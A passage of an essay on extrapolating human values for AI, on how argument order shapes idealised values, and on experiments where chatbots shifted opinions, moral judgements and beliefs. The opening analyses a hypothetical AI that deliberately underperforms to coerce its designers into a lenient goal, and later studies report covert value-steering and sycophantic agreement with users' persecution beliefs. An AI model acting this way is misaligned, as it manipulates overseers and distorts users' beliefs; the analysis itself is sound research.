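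The AI might gain from being simulated by the deliberators. Suppose they can return a demanding goal or a lenient one. A cooperative AI could score 0.7 out of 1 on the demanding goal, which would give living people 7 units of benefit. But the AI adopts a policy of doing almost nothing useful unless the goal is lenient. The deliberators simulate it and find that the demanding goal would give people 1 unit of benefit and the lenient goal 4. They return the lenient goal, on which the AI scores 1. The policy has worked as a threat, although the AI never sent it to the deliberators and never has to carry it out.

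Whether an AI would behave like this depends on how it makes decisions. If it considers only what its actions cause, it treats the goal as already settled and pursues it as well as it can. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) instead chooses the policy that is best overall, counting every place where someone predicts or computes its choice. Such an agent could have a reason to make the threat.

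Another participant in the discussion replied that the AI can't control a deliberation that receives no input from it. The hypothetical people should therefore begin without input from the AI, and they shouldn't run it inside their deliberation, for the same reason that they shouldn't run any other dangerous AI there. On this view, the AI may affect its score without influencing the people who decide how to score it. They could let it in once they understood enough to do so safely.

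The deliberators can follow this advice by first writing a rule for scoring complete histories and then applying it to the AI. A threat then achieves nothing, because nobody adjusts the rule in response. But deliberators who refuse to think about the AI may miss a loophole it will exploit. A ban on thinking about the AI would also be hard to enforce, because clever people can guess much of its behaviour from general principles without simulating it.

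Arbital suggests editing the deliberators to deal with a related problem. Most people's extrapolated wishes might horrify those who built the AI. Most people might, for example, want it to be legal to keep artificial people as slaves. Under Arbital's proposal, the AI first extrapolates the volition of everyone on Earth. It then extrapolates the project's contributors separately and lets them accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given the power. The contributors vote again, and if they reject the second result, the AI shuts down safely.

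The idealised public might anticipate the vote and ask for a milder form of slavery that the contributors would barely tolerate. The contributors would then have shaped the details of the result, although they only had a yes-or-no vote. To prevent this "UDT influence", Arbital proposes that the AI should delete any worry an extrapolated person has about being checked, and extrapolate the person without it. The AI would also remove strategic thoughts from the contributors, so that they judge whether the result is too horrible to allow without considering whether rejecting it would get them something they like better.

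Deleting these thoughts would stop the bargaining, but it isn't clear which thoughts are strategic. "Could I defend this to the people it affects?" is a worry about being checked, but many people would also call it part of their conscience. Without it, the extrapolated public might be more honest about what it wants and also more callous. Whoever decides which thoughts count as strategy and which as conscience gains some control over the outcome, even though the AI hasn't changed people's actual values.

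### The order of the arguments

The people who run an extrapolation may have a great deal of control even if they never edit anyone. Carlsmith notes that a person who eventually learns every fact, reads every book and has every relevant experience may still end up with different values depending on the order. One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists.

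Suppose Omar gives other people's interests a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and his idealisation includes reading this novel and spending a year nursing the sick. The novel halves the weight for any reader below 0.6 and doesn't affect anyone else. The nursing adds 0.3 for anyone at 0.4 or above, but doesn't affect people below that because they are too detached.

| Order | Weight after the first | Weight after the second |
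|---|---|---|
| Novel, then nursing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nursing, then novel | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both versions of Omar have read the same novel and done the same work, so requiring full information doesn't favour either. If the AI picks the order, and egoists are easier to satisfy, it has the same motive as the child who chose which parent to ask. Fixing w₀ doesn't remove this motive, because the choice of order lies inside E.

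Discretion grows quickly with the number of arguments. Ten arguments can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. If each order led to a different result, whoever chose the order would have log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits of influence over the outcome. Yudkowsky wants the programmers to have far less. He suggests they might get three tries at finding an acceptable way to extrapolate, which he counts as 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), and should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen. He would also accept a rule that tries a second order of evaluation if the first produces no agreement, but not one that searches all possible orders. A wide search would probably find some order in which people happened to agree, and that agreement would be due more to the search than to their values.

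An AI could instead run the reflection in many orders and act only on what the results have in common. Both versions of Omar, for instance, give other people a weight of at least 0.25. Carlsmith finds this kind of partial consensus plausible. Few of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. But someone still has to choose which experiences go on the list to be reordered. If the list held ten egoist novels and one year of nursing, and the AI shuffled it at random, ten out of every eleven reflections would begin with a novel.

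"Full information" accounts of a person's good face a similar difficulty. They define that good by what an ideal advisor, a fully informed version of the person, would want for them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the advisor seems to need to know what living each one is like, but living one first would affect how the advisor experiences the other. The advisor could avoid this by forgetting the first life before starting the second, but would still have to remember both at the end and weigh them from a single point of view.

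Connie Rosati doubted in 1995 that such a point of view exists. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains the doubt by contrasting the choice between lives with the choice between ice creams. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't mean acquiring different tastes, but anyone deciding whether to be attentive and kind to other people or to live in "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding which sensitivities to develop and which to stifle. An advisor who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no character left on which to base a preference. Rosati also argued that a person may not care what their advisor wants. A blunt man with little empathy might be unmoved by an advisor who feels every hurt he causes his friends.

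Norlin thinks Rosati shows that an ideal advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments leave room for accounts that give people only as much knowledge as they are capable of having. Sobel also objects that a perfected advisor might find its ordinary self's life so inferior that it would recommend death. A commenter on Arbital's article proposes a similar limit in reply, arguing that an advisor with only the knowledge and skills the person could gain with enough time and resources will see the ordinary self as misinformed, not hopeless.

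Such limits keep the advisor recognisable. Carlsmith imagines that without them, his fully informed self might need a brain the size of a galaxy and might want to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, which it could only describe as "kind of like happiness". But limits also give the designers more discretion. If a person can take in only a hundred books, it matters which hundred the designers choose and in what order the person reads them.

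### Do different reflections agree?

The choice of order would be harmless if every careful reflection reached the same conclusions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives some reasons to hope for this. Much moral disagreement may come from factual disputes, or from errors that people would admit once someone pointed them out, and advanced AI could help with both. Each person might eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

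The essay nevertheless argues that people are likely to diverge. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever their directions, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, it argues, people have done so little moral reflection that their present agreement is weak evidence about where they would end up. They now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because both help with almost any goal. With much greater power over their lives, someone who valued pleasure above all might aim for undifferentiated bliss, while someone who valued satisfied preferences would want a life full of them. AI advisers could widen the gap, since people might choose advisers with different training and personalities.

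Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses the philosopher James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. If goodness doesn't depend on what people want, the two Omars are looking for the same thing when they reflect, and at least one of them has made a mistake. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that if some moral judgements hold universally, an AI with a developed capacity for open reflection could come to share some of them with humans. Since either humans or the AI could be badly mistaken, agreement on only a few judgements wouldn't refute universal morality, nor would agreement prove that both were right.

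Some people think AI systems already provide evidence of convergence. In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether good is a "natural abstraction" (a concept that many kinds of mind would arrive at independently), the researcher davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, frontier language models grasped what it is to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. But these models learned from much the same human writing, and their developers trained them towards similar standards of behaviour, so they could agree with one another even if reflection had no natural endpoint.

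Discussion can also produce agreement. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates in which language models decided who was to blame in everyday moral dilemmas. The researchers tracked 48 values in the models' explanations. When the models agreed on a verdict, the values they invoked became more alike, and some that changed their verdict took up values that only their opponent had mentioned in the first round. The rules of the exchange also influenced the judgements.

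The experiment doesn't show how people would reflect. But CEV is based on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so simulating it also requires rules about who hears whom and when. Two designers who start from the same snapshot could choose different rules and get different agreements, each of which the simulated people would sincerely endorse.

Carlsmith concludes that people can't always defer to the self they would become under ideal conditions, because there may be no single such self. He treats his possible selves as advisers whom he may ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could simply reject that self. He thinks people have to create themselves, often "in the here and now". If he is right, an AI should partly serve choices that people have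 not yet made. A snapshot can't contain those choices, and people will make them in a world that the AI has already begun to change.

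## What experiments show about AI systems changing what people want

Experiments can help show how far AI has already begun to change people. If its effects are small and fade, a recent snapshot of people's values may be nearly as good as one taken before AI could influence them. If the effects last, it matters more whether people have learned something or an AI has steered them. Most of the evidence concerns political opinions, which are easy to measure before and after a conversation. A few studies cover moral judgements, general values, or how much people want the company of AI.

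### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the chatbot which side to argue. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points towards its side, compared with a control group. In the first experiment, which used an earlier version, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

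*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments around elections in the US, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. After three to five rounds of dialogue, voters had moved towards the chatbot's side, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the same would happen in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

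*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Its chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. When 2,782 participants rated their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, people who talked to an AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while people who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

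These results are fairly reassuring about any single conversation, since a shift of 1.9 points would probably make little difference to a snapshot. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and these experiments don't show whether the small shifts that remain after each conversation add up, level off, or cancel out because different chatbots argue for different things.

Opinions also don't reliably predict what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between a chatbot's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. In one of its experiments, giving people information about an issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes and the worst for getting them to sign a petition. So if reference values should include what people act on, attitude surveys may miss some of an AI's influence and exaggerate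 the rest.

### Moral judgements and values

Someone can change their mind about a tax after learning what it does, without any change in their values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change moral judgements rather than policy opinions. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5.

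Forty-seven people returned two weeks later. Their average rating of acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and was 6.8 when they returned. Twenty-six people had also judged some acts mildly, and their ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the comparison acts hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. Their views on punishing the acts changed less consistently.

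One weakness is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something twice. The comparison acts don't rule out this drift as the explanation, because they included both high and low ratings, whose drifts could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks did rule it out, but the result would be more convincing if they had randomly chosen which way the chatbot argued.

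Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied chatbots that were not instructed to persuade anyone. They asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner likes the city you live in. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

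Compared with reading, talking moved people's priorities towards personal goals relative to social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. This is between a third and a half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. The difference was close to zero by the third dilemma, later in the same session. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time people spent on the dilemma may explain part of the temporary shift. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants were converging on one ranking of values.

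An idealisation procedure could discount a shift this brief, as it would Alice's craving for fast food on a bad evening. The shift that Teng and colleagues found is more of a problem for a snapshot because it lasted two weeks. However, their participants rated the same few acts each time, and some may have remembered and repeated their last answer. Neither experiment shows that a chatbot can permanently change someone's general values.

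AI can also change how much people want AI companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared versions of a chatbot that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions reported a 5.8-percentage-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. The effect was largest for moderately relationship-seeking versions. The paper raises the concern that repeated exposure could create a self-reinforcing cycle of demand. If so, an AI that served people's wish for its company would strengthen that wish, much as soothing Alice led her to value being soothed.

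It is harder to tell whether such a wish is good for people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, which the paper links to less contact with other people. But people whose friendships were already failing may have been more likely to keep turning to AI. The analysis corrects for the many participants who dropped out, but it can't fully make up for their missing answers.

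### Facts, false claims and the choice of side

The political chatbots seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In their 2026 experiments, they made some chatbots write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

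When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it was more persuasive, and it taught people more but also misled them more. With those instructions, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Taking 25 and 10 as round figures, a person heard about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones in the first case, and about 8 and 2 in the second.

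The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When told to make things up, one model made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. People didn't resist the false claims, though. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

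Idealisation should remove opinions that rest on false claims, but it may do less about opinions that rest on a one-sided selection of true ones. In these experiments, the researchers chose which side the chatbot would argue, and the chatbot then found evidence for it. Lin and colleagues' pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters towards Trump, and their pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters towards Harris. Maya's tutor would have led her to a different conclusion if life in the commune had been miserable, whereas a chatbot assigned a side argues for the same conclusion whatever the facts are, even if everything it says is true. People can learn a great deal from advocates when they hear both sides, as juries do.

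People do discount some influence when they can see its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who saw a chatbot as politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive and less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. This protection depends on noticing the bias, which Teng and colleagues' participants apparently didn't.

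### Flattery, approval and regret

Outside experiments, people mostly choose what to discuss with an AI, and the AI may influence them by agreeing with what they already think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind of distortion.

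Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through flattery. For example, users who suspected that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them asked whether they were right. Claude emphatically agreed, and they built larger theories on its answers.

In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users went on believing it. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted. Many of these users regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

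Users' ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, approval was above average when someone had adopted a distorted belief and below average when someone had acted against their values. This is evidence for the objection to self-endorsing policies. Later ratings were a useful warning when users could still see that something had gone wrong, but they were misleading when the conversation had changed what users believed.

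Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which Claude had actually distorted a user's value judgements. They consider this weak evidence that none occurred, because their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation. It would miss a user whose values had changed so completely that they saw no harm.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to make amends than those in the comparison group. But the comparison group's chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so its criticism may account for part of the difference.

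### When the AI also learns from its users

Developers train new models partly on what users write and prefer, so a model may learn opinions that an earlier version helped to form. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this loop. An AI and its users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each treats the other's opinion as independent evidence. A user who hears their own opinion back from the AI therefore counts it twice. With one AI and N − 1 users, everyone becomes confident in a false answer if

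(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. With 100 users, it is enough for both to be just over 0.1. The condition for repeated retraining to settle down has a similar form. But this model is about a quantity with a true value, so it applies to what people want only by analogy, unless questions about what to want also have right answers.

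Qiu and colleagues then analysed about 838,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models. Over a year, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed among people using GPT-4 and widened among people using GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards when new versions replaced old ones. When the researchers followed the same heavy users over time, all six measures showed a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. People may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, and someone who raises fewer moral questions with a chatbot doesn't necessarily have fewer values. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised trials with people.

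### A study that would come closer

All these studies measure what people say or do over periods from a few minutes to about a year, not what they would endorse after idealised reflection. In the notation used for Alice, they provide some evidence about w(a) but very little about E(w(a)).

A better study would look for differences that survive reflection. Researchers could randomly assign people one of four AI assistants for a year. When conversations turned to work or personal life, one assistant would argue for ambition, another would argue for spending more time with family and friends, a third would present both cases, and the fourth would offer no view. Beforehand, participants would agree to the experiment and record which kinds of influence they considered acceptable, so that the assistant couldn't change that standard. The researchers would then track participants' values and real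 choices, such as working hours, for several years.

After the first year, half the people in each group would spend some weeks reflecting. They would learn what their assistant had been trying to do, correct any false claims it had made, hear the best arguments on the other side, and talk to people from the other groups. The researchers would randomize the order of the arguments, since it may affect the result, as it did for Omar. The other half would continue as usual, to show how much the differences fade with time alone.

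If reflection removed the differences between the groups, a snapshot of people's values might not need to predate AI, because a good idealisation procedure could undo much of the influence. If people with different assistants still disagreed after reflecting and stood by their new values, that would be the best evidence yet that an AI can change what people endorse on reflection. Their earlier statements would then show whether they had considered that kind of influence acceptable.

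To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, a study needs about 1,570 people in each. With eight groups, it would need about 12,500 people, far fewer than the 2025 persuasion experiments had, though it would have to keep them enrolled for years. A few weeks of reflection would also be a poor substitute for knowing everything the AI knew. The reflection programme could make the groups' values converge just by persuading everyone of the same thing. To test for that, researchers could have two teams with opposing views each design a programme, then check whether both led to the same values.
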